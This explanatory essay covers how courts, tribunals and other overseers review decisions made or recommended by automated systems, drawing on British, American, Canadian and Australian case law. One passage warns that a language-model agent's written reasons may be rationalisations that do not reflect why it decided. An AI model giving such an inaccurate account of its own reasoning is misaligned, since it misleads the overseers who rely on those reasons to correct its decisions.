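# How overseers should audit the reasoning of automated decision systems

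## What it means to review an automated decision

Public bodies increasingly use automated decision systems, which are software that decides a case or recommends the decision to an official. An overseer is the person or body with authority to review that decision and to reverse it or send it back. In Britain the main routes of review are courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and internal review, though an ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) studies the obstacles that arise in all of these routes when software made the decision. Any overseer has to choose how closely to examine a decision. It can ask only whether the conclusion was unreasonable, or it can decide the case again.

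Suppose a woman claims Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, as a single person. An automated system compares her address with other records and finds that a man lives there too. Bank data show that he sends her money every month. The system infers from the shared address and the transfers that she lives with a partner, and it stops her payments. Universal Credit takes both partners' circumstances into account, so her claim as a single person fails if the inference is right. She denies that he is her partner.

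Denmark has a similar system. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that the Danish benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses fraud models that take in household size, household composition and evidence of cohabitation, and flag people whose circumstances are statistical outliers. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one of these models, called Really Single, is designed to predict a person's family or relationship status. Danish authorities disputed specific findings in the Amnesty report, and the agency defended its controls as proportionate and lawful. The Danish models select people for investigation, which stops short of what happens to the claimant above.

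### Deciding and recommending

That difference has consequences in British law. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required specific safeguards for significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. The person affected can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply where a human being takes a meaningful part, even if the machine's output shaped the outcome. People therefore have more specific rights when a decision is fully automated than when an official reads the system's recommendation and agrees with it. The public authority is legally responsible in both cases. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on a recommendation must make reasonable inquiries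 into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case.

It isn't always obvious whether a system is making decisions or only supporting them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, used to maintain that it made no automated decisions and only automated some rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records that position and objects that the automation was, in many cases, leading to significant errors in the decisions. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, focuses on what the official actually does. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), he says automation could be lawful where the official exercises more than token oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. An overseer would do well to start with the official's role,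 because it determines whose reasoning is under review.

### What each kind of system can show

A rule-based program applies conditions that a person wrote. For example, it might treat two adults as a couple if they share an address and money passes between them in three consecutive months. The overseer can read the condition, enter the claimant's data and get the same result. The overseer can also see if the condition is a bad one, provided somebody kept the version that was running when the decision was made.

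A statistical score is based on past cases. In a traditional statistical model, Sales explains, people choose the variables, and the model produces coefficients that show how much each one counts. A learning algorithm finds its own patterns in the data and produces no such account. This slightly overstates the difference, because developers can estimate afterwards how far each input moved a score. The documentation of Really Single contains such estimates, known as SHAP values, for inputs such as a "housing score", GIJN reports. Suppose the claimant scores 0.87 and the shared address contributed most. If the model is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 people with that score live with a partner. The overseer can't tell from the score whether the claimant is one of the other 13, and if no input recorded that the man rents a room from her, no breakdown of the inputs will reveal it.

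Sales distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, often to protect intellectual property; most people's inability to read code; and complexity that even the engineers cannot understand. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure to a restricted group, and with unreadable code by hearing from an expert, but neither step does much about complexity.

The newest automated decision systems are language-model agents, programs built around a model that generates text. They can search files, call other software and draft the decision letter. An agent can give the overseer far more to read than a system that only produces a score, including a log of its searches, the documents it opened, and reasons in ordinary prose. If ordinary software keeps the log, it is a record of what happened. The model writes the reasons itself, however, and they may be rationalisations, meaning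 reasons given for a decision that are not why it was made.

Polished reasons can be unreliable, as a Quebec case shows. An arbitrator rejected a health-care provider's claim for about $1.2 million because it was filed too late. According to Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, the provider's lawyers discovered that his reasons relied on articles and four decisions that did not exist. He had used AI to draft the reasons, and the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside. The lawyers could catch this because anyone can look up a citation, but a false account of how the evidence was weighed would have been much harder to catch.

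### Four parts of one decision

In the benefit case, the system's output may be a single database entry recording that the claimant has a partner. That entry combines an exercise of authority, a reading of a rule, some findings of fact and a judgement. An overseer has reason to treat each of these differently.

An overseer should first check whether the system has legal authority to decide, because nothing else matters without it. The Quebec court relied on the principle that a person to whom the law gives a power to decide cannot hand it on to someone else, including software, though it did not object to AI for research or administrative tasks. Legislation can displace this principle, as it has for British benefits, including Universal Credit. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a decision may be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".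 Services Australia lists a counterpart in Australian law, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. However, Parliament passed the British provision long before language models existed, and it presumes that a human is responsible for the computer. Counsel's *Good decision making* warns that where that responsibility is only nominal, the result may be an unlawful delegation or an unlawful fettering of discretion, which means applying a fixed policy without attending to the individual case. The overseer should determine for itself whether the power exists, because a decider that could settle the limits of its own power would have none.

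The overseer next checks how the program interprets the rule. Universal Credit treats two unmarried people as a couple if they are "living together as a married couple", and the DWP's guidance for its decision makers, *Universal Credit*, requires first that they belong to the same household. Sharing a dwelling is not enough, since lodgers may share a gas supply and split the cost of food, and spouses may separate while both refuse to move out. CPAG, a charity that advises claimants, likewise notes that former partners in one household may be able to show that they are no longer a couple. A program that equates "same address" with "same household" uses the wrong reading of the rule for every claimant it handles, which is a strong reason for the overseer to correct the reading itself. Legal systems differ on this, however. Canadian courts usually ask only whether the decision maker's reading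 was reasonable, under the test in *Vavilov* (2019).

Then there are the facts. Does the man live at the address, and what is the money for? Traditionally the overseer leaves such questions to the decider, who saw the witnesses and knows the file. A program that has read two database entries has no such advantage over an overseer who can read the same two entries. It may also go wrong although both entries are accurate. In 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, matched Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. It dropped an early check against payroll records that had been part of the pilot, and suspended payments on an initial 23,794 claims, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible, the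 National Audit Office reports. Some of the people affected had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic, which left only an outward journey in the data, as Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) explains. They really had taken the outward flight. The mistake lay in the step from "no recorded return" to "still abroad". (HMRC put the savings from the exercise at £60 million, and the auditors did not want it to give up on new methods.)

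If a power exists only when a certain fact is true, an English court may decide for itself whether that fact is true. The Supreme Court held this in 2009, in a dispute over whether young asylum seekers were children.

Even when every fact is settled, someone must still judge whether the relationship as a whole is comparable to a marriage. HMRC faced the same question for tax credits. It lists "signposts" that go back to a 1982 decision, including financial support, stability and public acknowledgement, and allows their weight to vary between relationships. Under the DWP guidance, no single factor is decisive, and there is "more to the determination than the cold, observable facts".

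In a worked example in *Universal Credit*, Louise moves in with Andy, a disabled man she has known since childhood, to be his carer. She cooks his meals, and he pays her £100 a week. They keep separate finances and do not socialise together. The decision maker finds that they share a household but are not a couple. A system given only addresses and bank transfers would find the same pattern here as in the case of the claimant who lost her benefit. Sales doubted in 2025 that AI was well adapted to evaluative judgements such as "good character". Models have improved a great deal since, but a better model would not help here without the missing evidence. Even with complete evidence, two sensible people might disagree about Louise and Andy, which is why overseers usually allow the decider more room on judgement than on the rule.

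These parts overlap, and much of an overseer's work is separating them. Udbetaling Danmark's *Simulation of state pension* explains that, under Danish rules, a person counts as cohabiting if she shares a household that brings joint financial or practical benefits like those of a couple. A study by Denmark's social appeals board, Ankestyrelsen's *Praksisundersøgelse om Udbetaling Danmarks vurdering af ægteskabslignende forhold i børnetilskuds- og pensionssager*, examines how Udbetaling Danmark applies this rule to real cases. It looks at whether the agency made an adequate overall assessment, whether it showed that the recipient had benefits from the relationship, and whether it judged those benefits comparable to those of married or cohabiting people. The last two questions are separate, since an agency could prove the benefits beyond doubt and still fail on the comparison.

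### Standards of review

A standard of review is the test a decision must fail before the overseer may disturb it. The range runs roughly as follows.

- Unreasonableness review asks whether a reasonable decider could have reached the conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right; the English version takes its name from the *Wednesbury* case.
- The evidence-sufficiency test, which is part of unreasonableness review, asks whether the evidence could support a particular finding of fact.
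- In re-decision, which lawyers call *de novo* or merits review, the overseer finds the facts again and substitutes its own conclusion.

The choice between the evidence-sufficiency test and re-decision can determine the outcome. An overseer might think that a shared address and monthly transfers could just about support a finding that the claimant has a partner, but that the man is more likely a lodger. The overseer would uphold the finding under the evidence-sufficiency test, but on re-decision the claimant would get her money back. An overseer who lets a decision stand despite disagreeing with it is showing deference.

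### Supervision and appeal

These standards rest on an older distinction between supervising a decision-maker and hearing an appeal from it. Lord Justice Denning explained the distinction clearly in the Court of Appeal case *R v Northumberland Compensation Appeal Tribunal, ex p. Shaw* (1951). Thomas Shaw, clerk to a hospital board, had lost his post when the National Health Service was introduced. The regulations entitled him to compensation based on his length of service, which they defined broadly, but the compensation tribunal counted only his years with the board. By the time the case reached the judges, everyone accepted that the tribunal had got the law wrong, but the Attorney-General argued that no court could do anything about it.

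Denning called the argument against intervening "formidable". Parliament had made the tribunal the judge of both fact and law and had provided no appeal, so a court that corrected its mistakes might seem to be taking a power nobody had given it. He answered that the King's Bench, which controlled lower tribunals, had always acted "not in an appellate capacity, but in a supervisory capacity". It could quash a decision if the record, meaning the documents preserved from the proceedings, showed an error of law on its face. It then left the tribunal to rehear the case, and could order it to do so, rather than substituting its own view as a court of appeal would. Lord Justice Morris added that the remedy must not become "the cloak of an appeal in disguise". Lord Justice Singleton agreed with the result but plainly thought the arrangement second best, and hoped Parliament would create rights of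 appeal on difficult questions of law.

Courts have since come to review much more than errors of law on the record. In *Democracy Watch* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a provision that shielded an ethics commissioner's decisions from review on questions of fact and law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms* summarises the ruling as holding that the constitution protects review of the legality of all aspects of a decision, including findings of fact, and that an irrational decision is necessarily unlawful. A supervising court can therefore examine whether the finding that the claimant has a partner was lawful, but it may have to let the finding stand even if it thinks the finding is mistaken.

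Denning's remedy also assumes a decider who can learn from being overruled. Shaw's tribunal could read the judgment and count the years it had left out. Remittal, which means sending a decision back to be explained or made again, works differently when the decider is a program. An unchanged rule-based program will stop the claimant's benefit again if it is given the same address and transfers. A language model might answer differently on a second run, but perhaps only because its output varies from run to run. For the new decision to be worth more than the old one, the overseer has to send the case back with a corrected rule, more evidence about the man and the money, or a human to decide it.

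## Checking whether a conclusion is unreasonable

Lawyers call a conclusion unreasonable only if no sensible decider could have reached it or if the decider reached it in a seriously flawed way. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which most people call a decision unreasonable when they think it is badly wrong. The overseer judges reasonableness on the law and the evidence at the time of the decision.

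Courts in England, the United States and Canada all apply some version of this test. They differ mainly in how much they expect of the decision-maker's reasoning.

### The English, American and Canadian tests

The English test comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The council in Wednesbury had allowed a cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, with or without an adult. The owners argued that the condition was unreasonable, and Lord Greene rejected the argument. He said a court can check whether the council considered something irrelevant or neglected something it had to consider. If the council passes that check, the court can still intervene where the conclusion is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it".

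Greene thought that proving a conclusion unreasonable "would require something overwhelming". His example, taken from an earlier judge, was a teacher dismissed for having red hair. He admitted that the categories overlap, since a school that dismisses someone for her hair has also considered something irrelevant. But he insisted that the judge's own opinion does not count. People all over the country sincerely disagreed about whether children should be allowed into cinemas on Sundays, and Parliament had left the choice to councils.

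In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading account is in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of them. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency decided that the rule might achieve little for a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it. That sounds sensible enough, but the agency had given no thought to the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court told it to think again. Normally, Justice White wrote, an agency acts arbitrarily if it

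- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to its expertise.

Canada's test is the most explicit about reasoning. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names, and he grew up believing he was Canadian. In 2014 an official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of diplomats and other "employees" of foreign governments. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the official could not reasonably apply the exception to a child whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities.

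In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada described two kinds of serious flaw. The reasoning may not hold together, perhaps because it is circular or starts from an absurd premise, or the decision may be untenable given the law and the facts. The challenger has to show that the flaw is central, and a court should not go on a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". Paul Daly writes in *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* (Administrative Law Matters) that, in practice, most cases depend on whether the decision fits the statute, because obviously flawed reasons are rarer.

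The Canadian test also becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. If a decision threatens someone's livelihood, the reasons given to that person must reflect this, so an official who stops a claimant's only income must give her more than a form letter. According to a summary from the Supreme Court of Canada, two of the nine judges thought the new approach gave courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. The court has nevertheless kept to this approach. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes a later immigration case, *Pepa v. Canada*, as part of a continuing trend of insisting on adequate justification.

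### Flaws in the reasoning and flaws in the outcome

An outcome can be defensible even if the decider reached it badly. Suppose the benefits system treats the claimant as having a partner partly because she has paid her rent late. Late rent has nothing to do with whether she has a partner. If it made a material difference, the decision is unlawful, even though the shared address and the transfers might have supported the same finding on their own. Orderly reasons that cite the right rule can also lead to an unreasonable outcome. If the file shows that the man is her father, no reasonable decider could find that the two live together as a married couple.

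An English court drew the same distinction in *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018). It explained that a decision may be irrational because the outcome lies outside the range open to a reasonable decider, or because the process contained a serious logical or methodological error. The government had cut lawyers' fees for reading evidence in criminal cases, relying on a statistical analysis of the costs that was too flawed for it to reasonably use. The court set the decision aside without having to decide what the right fee was. This precedent is useful for automated systems because much of what can go wrong in them is methodological.

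An overseer can test the outcome with the rule and the evidence, but testing the reasoning also requires a true account of how the decider used them to reach the outcome. When a language model writes that account, it is far from certain to be true. *Vavilov* accepts that where a decider gave no reasons and the record does not reveal them, the review will concentrate on the outcome. A system that produces only a score therefore escapes much of the scrutiny that a system producing written reasons would face. *Vavilov* limits this advantage, because a court will generally set a decision aside if the law requires reasons and the decider gave none.

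The American and Canadian judges also agree that a court cannot replace a poor explanation with a better one of its own, although they will uphold an imperfect explanation if they can follow it. By the same logic, an agency challenged over last year's score should not be able to ask a language model for a justification today and present it as the basis of the decision.

The remedies may also differ. A Canadian court that finds a flaw in the reasoning will usually send the case back to the decision-maker, who may properly reach the same result with better reasoning. If only one outcome is possible, as with the father and daughter, sending the case back would only delay the claimant's money.

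### The minister who disagreed with a council

The leading English case on what a supervisor may do under this standard concerns schools in Tameside, near Manchester. In 1975 the education secretary approved the Labour council's plan to stop selecting secondary pupils by ability from September 1976. In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of the council after campaigning to keep the grammar schools, which select their pupils by ability. The new council kept most of the roughly 3,000 existing school allocations. It proposed to use school reports, records and interviews to select pupils for 240 places at two grammar schools, and 783 children applied.

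Section 68 of the Education Act 1944 allowed the minister to direct a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting or proposing to act "unreasonably". On 11 June the education secretary, Fred Mulley, directed Tameside to carry out the old plan. Hansard's *Secondary Education Tameside* records that he told the House of Commons that day that extensive preparations had already been made. The council refused to comply. One court ordered it to obey, the Court of Appeal reversed that order two weeks later, and the minister appealed. With the school term approaching, the judges heard the case at the end of July and announced on 2 August that he had lost.

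In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords held that the minister could not intervene merely because he disagreed with the council. Lord Salmon added that he could not intervene even if the council was "mistaken or wrong". The minister had to ask whether any reasonable council could do what Tameside was proposing.

The minister's grounds were inadequate when judged by that question. He had relied on teaching appointments, building contracts and course planning, which Lord Wilberforce considered "completely exploded". His remaining objection was that there was too little time to select pupils fairly. A former chief education officer of Gloucestershire thought the process would take twelve weeks. But panels in the London borough of Barnet had selected 850 children from about 3,000 in ten working days, and a headmaster with long experience in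 Lancashire thought twenty teachers could do Tameside's selection in a week. When experts disagree, a council can reasonably side with either view. Viscount Dilhorne also found it curious that the minister worried so much about the quality of the selection for 240 places when the plan he preferred had no selection.

The council's one serious difficulty was that teachers' unions opposed the plan, and only three of 49 primary head teachers had agreed to supply the records and assessments it needed. Lord Diplock thought the minister should have asked whether the threat of non-cooperation made it unreasonable for the council to still be pursuing its plan on 11 June. The minister's letter did not show that he had considered this. Several judges believed the head teachers would have cooperated once they knew the minister would not step in.

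Diplock said the court must decide whether the minister did "ask himself the right question" and take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. English judges still use this wording. Lawyers often cite the case for the second part, the duty to inquire, and Huq takes Diplock to have found that the minister was inadequately informed. Diplock said only that this "seems likely", and based his conclusion on the minister's failure to ask the right question. Later courts have kept the duty to inquire fairly light. Huq explains that in a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that an authority breaches the duty only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it had found out. Showing that more inquiries would have been sensible is not enough.

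Mulley told the Commons that he accepted the ruling "without any reservations whatsoever", according to Hansard (1976).

The case had two overseers, the minister reviewing the council and the judges reviewing the minister. The minister lost because he treated a power to stop unreasonable action as a power to prefer his own plan. An official who may reverse an automated decision only if it is unreasonable would make the same mistake by replacing "partner" with "lodger" just because "lodger" seems more likely. But the official can still examine the facts behind the decision. Although the statute in *Tameside* required only that the minister be "satisfied", Wilberforce held that a court could ask whether the facts behind his judgment existed and whether he had taken them into account. An overseer can likewise ask whether the address match and the bank transfers exist and whether the system took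 them into account.

### When the evidence could support a finding

A more specific test, the evidence-sufficiency test, applies to findings of fact. The British version comes from a tax case, *Edwards v Bairstow* (1955). Two men bought a complete cotton-spinning plant they never intended to use and sold it off in lots at a profit of about £18,000. The tax commissioners, who decided the facts, found that this was not a trading venture, so the profit was not taxed. The House of Lords reversed them. The commissioners had not misstated the law, but Lord Radcliffe explained that a court can infer a legal error when no one who acted judicially and understood the law could have reached the same conclusion on those facts.

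Lawyers sometimes say there was "no evidence" for an unreasonable finding. Radcliffe preferred to say that the only reasonable conclusion contradicts it. His wording is more accurate, because the commissioners in *Edwards v Bairstow* had plenty of evidence, nearly all of it against their finding. In the benefit case, the claimant would normally appeal first to a tribunal that finds the facts for itself. The *Edwards v Bairstow* test would matter if she lost there and appealed again, because the further appeal is only on points of law.

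American courts look for "substantial evidence", a lower standard than the name suggests. The Supreme Court defined it in 1938 as relevant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), it added that judges must consider the whole record, including evidence against the finding. An overseer who sees the address match should therefore also weigh a signed lodging agreement in the same file.

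A later disability case, *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), raises a problem similar to that of secret software. An expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorting jobs that Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, could still do. She based the figures on her own surveys and would not hand them over, because they contained confidential client information. The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to adopt a rule that such testimony can never be substantial evidence. The decision gives an agency less support than it might claim for relying on a score from a confidential model, because Biestek's lawyer could question the expert about her methods and challenge her answers, which is impossible with a score.

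The law is different when the dispute is about what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may learn from the agency's view and must respect any discretion Congress gave it. They still defer to agencies on findings of fact. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must establish what power Congress granted, and whether the agency stayed within it, before asking whether the agency used that power arbitrarily.

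With a rule-based program this division is fairly easy to apply. If the code treats everyone at one address as one household, it contains a reading of the law, and an American judge would give that reading no special weight. Whether the man lives at the address is a question of fact. (A reading can also fail Canada's more lenient test, as the official in *Vavilov* discovered.)

Fact and law are much harder to separate in a model trained on past decisions. Suppose that for years officials wrongly treated lodgers who paid by bank transfer as partners, and a model trained on those decisions gives our claimant a high score. The score reflects the officials' mistake about the law as well as her living arrangements. An overseer who defers to it as a finding of fact will also be deferring on a legal question by accident. To avoid this, the overseer has to find out whether the model was trained to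 predict if people actually had partners or if officials decided that they did.

### Do the reasons for restraint apply to a machine?

The argument for letting a possibly mistaken decision stand has three main premises: the legislature gave the decision to this decider, the decider knows more about the subject than the overseer, and closer review would take too many resources. Greene relied on the first two in *Wednesbury*, where Parliament had entrusted the matter to a council with the relevant knowledge and experience and had provided no appeal.

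The first premise only partly holds for a machine. British law allows a computer to make benefit decisions, so an overseer can't object merely because software made one. But the Act that allows this also gives claimants a right to appeal, which suggests that Parliament did not expect those decisions to stand just because they were defensible. In *Vavilov*, the Canadian judges drew the same inference from statutory appeals generally. Tameside's councillors could point to an election, and a department can answer to Parliament for a policy its officials adopted. But if a model learned during training to give bank transfers heavy weight and no official considered whether it should, the legislature's trust in the department does little to support that choice.

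The premise about expertise is the hardest to assess. Canadian courts used to weigh the decider's expertise when choosing how closely to review a decision. Since *Vavilov*, they have started from the legislature's choice of decider, and expertise counts when the reasons demonstrate it. That seems a good rule for machines. A bare score of 0.87 doesn't demonstrate expertise, but test results might. If the department tested the system on 5,000 closed cases in which investigators later established the truth, and it was right more often than experienced officials, the overseer should take its findings seriously. Those results still would not be a reason to uphold a finding after the claimant has produced a lodging agreement that the system was never given.

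In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem raises a different objection to treating software like an official. Judges can't observe an official's reasoning directly either, so they check the procedure and trust it to produce honest reasoning. Salem argues that this works because public servants swear an oath, have protection if they speak up, and are subject to freedom of information laws. None of this applies to an AI model. But the people who buy, test and operate the model are still public servants, and their documents remain open to request, so some safeguards remain. Salem's point about suppliers is stronger. Commercial licences often keep a model's design and training data from the agency, so even a conscientious official may be unable to find out what is wrong.

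Salem also argues that an agency can't know whether a model relied on an improper factor such as race. This goes too far, because an overseer with access to the system can submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's race or sex, and compare the results. But his argument is useful as a warning that such tests may miss some biases. Amazon discovered that its experimental recruiting model marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and abandoned the model because it couldn't be sure there were no other biases.

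Software changes the argument about cost more than the other two. An overseer who reopens the facts still has to interview people, collect documents and perhaps hold a hearing. But checking how the system reasoned often takes little work. The overseer can remove the address match, run the case again and see whether the result changes. One check may cover thousands of people, because the same program decided all their cases. When HMRC wrongly inferred that parents were still abroad, a close look at a handful of files might have exposed a mistake that affected many others. Overseers can fairly cite cost for not deciding every case again, but it is a poor reason to check only the conclusion.

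All of these tests compare the decision with what a reasonable decider would have done. When a machine makes the decision, the overseer should compare it with what a reasonable official with the same legal duties would have done, not with what a reasonably good program would have done. If other programs were the standard, a mistake common to all of them would count as reasonable.

### An amputee, a visa officer and a lodger

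In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people could receive under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. One man's assessor recorded no foot problems because the man was an amputee, and the algorithm cut his care. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, the system harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients. That can't be right as stated, because the algorithm set hours only for the much smaller group receiving home care. The figure presumably refers to that group.

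An overseer who could see the assessment would catch this mistake under any version of unreasonableness review, without having to understand the software at all. The answer "no foot problems" was literally true, but no sensible nurse would take it to mean that a man with a missing foot needed less help. In the language of *State Farm*, the agency had entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

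Other errors in the same system were harder to see. During the litigation, the program was also found to handle cerebral palsy wrongly. Imagine a woman with cerebral palsy whose care falls from 40 hours a week to 32. A reasonable assessor might have chosen either number, so an overseer who looked only at the outcome would probably uphold the cut. To find the mistake, the overseer would need the program's rules or an expert who could explain them. The people who challenged the system eventually won on another ground. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of it.

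Canadian immigration officers process applications with Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through many files quickly. It also offers standard wording for refusals. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man argued that the refusal of his work permit was unreasonable because it relied on artificial intelligence of unknown reliability. The Federal Court disagreed. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and that a court should assess that decision and the record under *Vavilov* whether or not AI had contributed. The court has taken a similar approach in other Chinook cases.

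This approach has considerable merit, because an officer can make a sound decision with a poor tool or a terrible one with no tool. It can also catch some of the harm that software does. If the spreadsheet left out a letter from the applicant's employer, the judge could find the letter in the record and notice that the officer never dealt with it. If the officer pasted in a standard refusal that ignored the applicant's main argument, the reasons would fail review however the officer produced them.

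But software can influence a decision in ways the decision does not show. If software marked an application as risky and the officer therefore read it more sceptically, the refusal might look ordinary. The Chinook cases do not settle what a court should do about that. The immigration department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions, so *Haghshenas* is weak authority for a system that does weigh the evidence. A court might be able to use the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires departments to give notice of automated decision systems, explain the decisions made with them and document their use. The directive is policy and does not bind courts, but a law-firm guide on Mondaq suggests that a department's failure to follow it could bear on whether a decision was reasonable.

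Suppose a language-model agent had properly handled the case of the claimant who lost her benefit. It found the shared address and fourteen monthly payments of £450. She said the man was her lodger and sent a letter from her sister confirming it, but there was no written agreement. The agent gave the letter little weight because it came from a relative. It applied the right definition of a couple and found that she had a partner, but the man was in fact her lodger.

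Her challenge would probably fail under every version of the test. The agent considered everything important, relied on nothing irrelevant, and gave reasons that make sense. A careful official could have reached the same conclusion from the same file. Lord Salmon noted in *Tameside*, quoting an earlier judge, that "not every mistaken exercise of judgment is unreasonable".

English law has an exception for some mistakes of fact. Under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a court can intervene if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the mistake was not the claimant's fault, and it played a material part in the decision. That could help a parent who HMRC believed was abroad but whose passport stamps prove otherwise. It would not help our claimant, because she and the department disagree about whether the man is a lodger.

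Suppose instead that the department used the statistical model and stopped payments to 1,000 people who each scored 0.87. If the model is well calibrated, about 130 of them have no partner. Suppose too that every file contains a shared address, regular transfers and a denial. If that evidence is enough to support the finding in one case, it is enough in all of them, so an overseer who reviews the files one at a time will uphold all 1,000 decisions.

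## Deciding the facts again

An overseer who decides the benefit case again asks whether the claimant has a partner, not whether the department could reasonably have found that she does. A reasonableness test would not catch the language-model agent's error in mistaking a lodger for a partner. Deciding the case again could correct that error, depending on what the overseer is allowed to examine.

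### The same file, new evidence or a blind second look

In the narrowest form of review, the overseer decides the facts again using only the file the system had. For the woman with the lodger, that file contains the shared address, fourteen payments of £450 and her sister's letter. The overseer might believe the letter even though the agent did not. But rereading the file won't supply a fact that was never in it.

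A wider form lets the overseer take new evidence. The claimant can bring text messages about the rent, or the man can come and answer questions. An Australian case illustrates the difference. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a casual worker it calls Ms D. An automated system calculated that she owed A$2,203.24 in overpaid benefits. She asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day confirming the debt. She then submitted her payslips and asked again, and a specialist used them to recalculate the debt as A$332.21.

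Overseers also differ in whether they know the system's answer before they form their own. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which researchers call automation bias, so an overseer who has already seen "partner: 0.87" may not be giving an independent opinion. Agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right if the overseer reached it without seeing the system's. This is nearly impossible to arrange in an appeal, because the overseer already knows that the claimant lost. But the overseer can still write down a provisional finding before opening the system's score and reasons.

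### Merits review and full jurisdiction

Australia's merits review is the best-known system for deciding cases again. A 1975 statute created the country's general tribunal, and a 1976 statute created its Ombudsman. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) counts both as part of a single package of reforms.

The tribunal must reach the "correct or preferable" decision, a phrase from a 1979 deportation case, *Drake*. "Correct" applies where the law allows only one answer, such as whether the man is a partner or a lodger. "Preferable" applies where the official had a choice, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship. The tribunal has the official's powers and may choose differently, which the minister in *Tameside* could not do. It can usually consider evidence that the official never saw.

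British benefit tribunals also decide the facts again, but under the Social Security Act 1998 they must ignore circumstances that did not exist when the department made its decision. The claimant can produce a lodging agreement from last year that she has only just found, but to rely on the man having moved out a month after her payments stopped, she would have to make a new claim.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an independent tribunal in decisions about their "civil rights and obligations", which covers most benefit disputes. A benefits office is not independent, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts this if a later body has "full jurisdiction" over the case. Full jurisdiction does not always require a complete rehearing. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning case, the Court accepted an appeal limited to points of law because a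 specialist inspector had already held a fair hearing on questions that were partly matters of policy.

The European Court reached the opposite result in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006). A woman had asked for backdated housing benefit, and her claim depended largely on whether she had a good excuse for being late. The review board, which included councillors from the authority that would have to pay, did not believe her. The High Court could check whether the board had behaved reasonably, but it could not hear her evidence and decide whether she was telling the truth. The European Court found a violation. It has not always been as strict since. In *Ali v United Kingdom* (2015), it accepted limited review of a housing decision even though the parties disagreed about whether the applicant had received a letter.

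These cases suggest that an automated decision most needs a body that can find the facts when the dispute is about whether to believe the claimant. A program that infers a relationship from bank transfers does so without a hearing and without the inspector's independence, so someone should listen to the claimant.

### Is human intervention a fresh decision?

Data protection law gives people a right that resembles re-decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.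 Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them. A benefit claimant may therefore depend on whatever safeguards the legislature chose.

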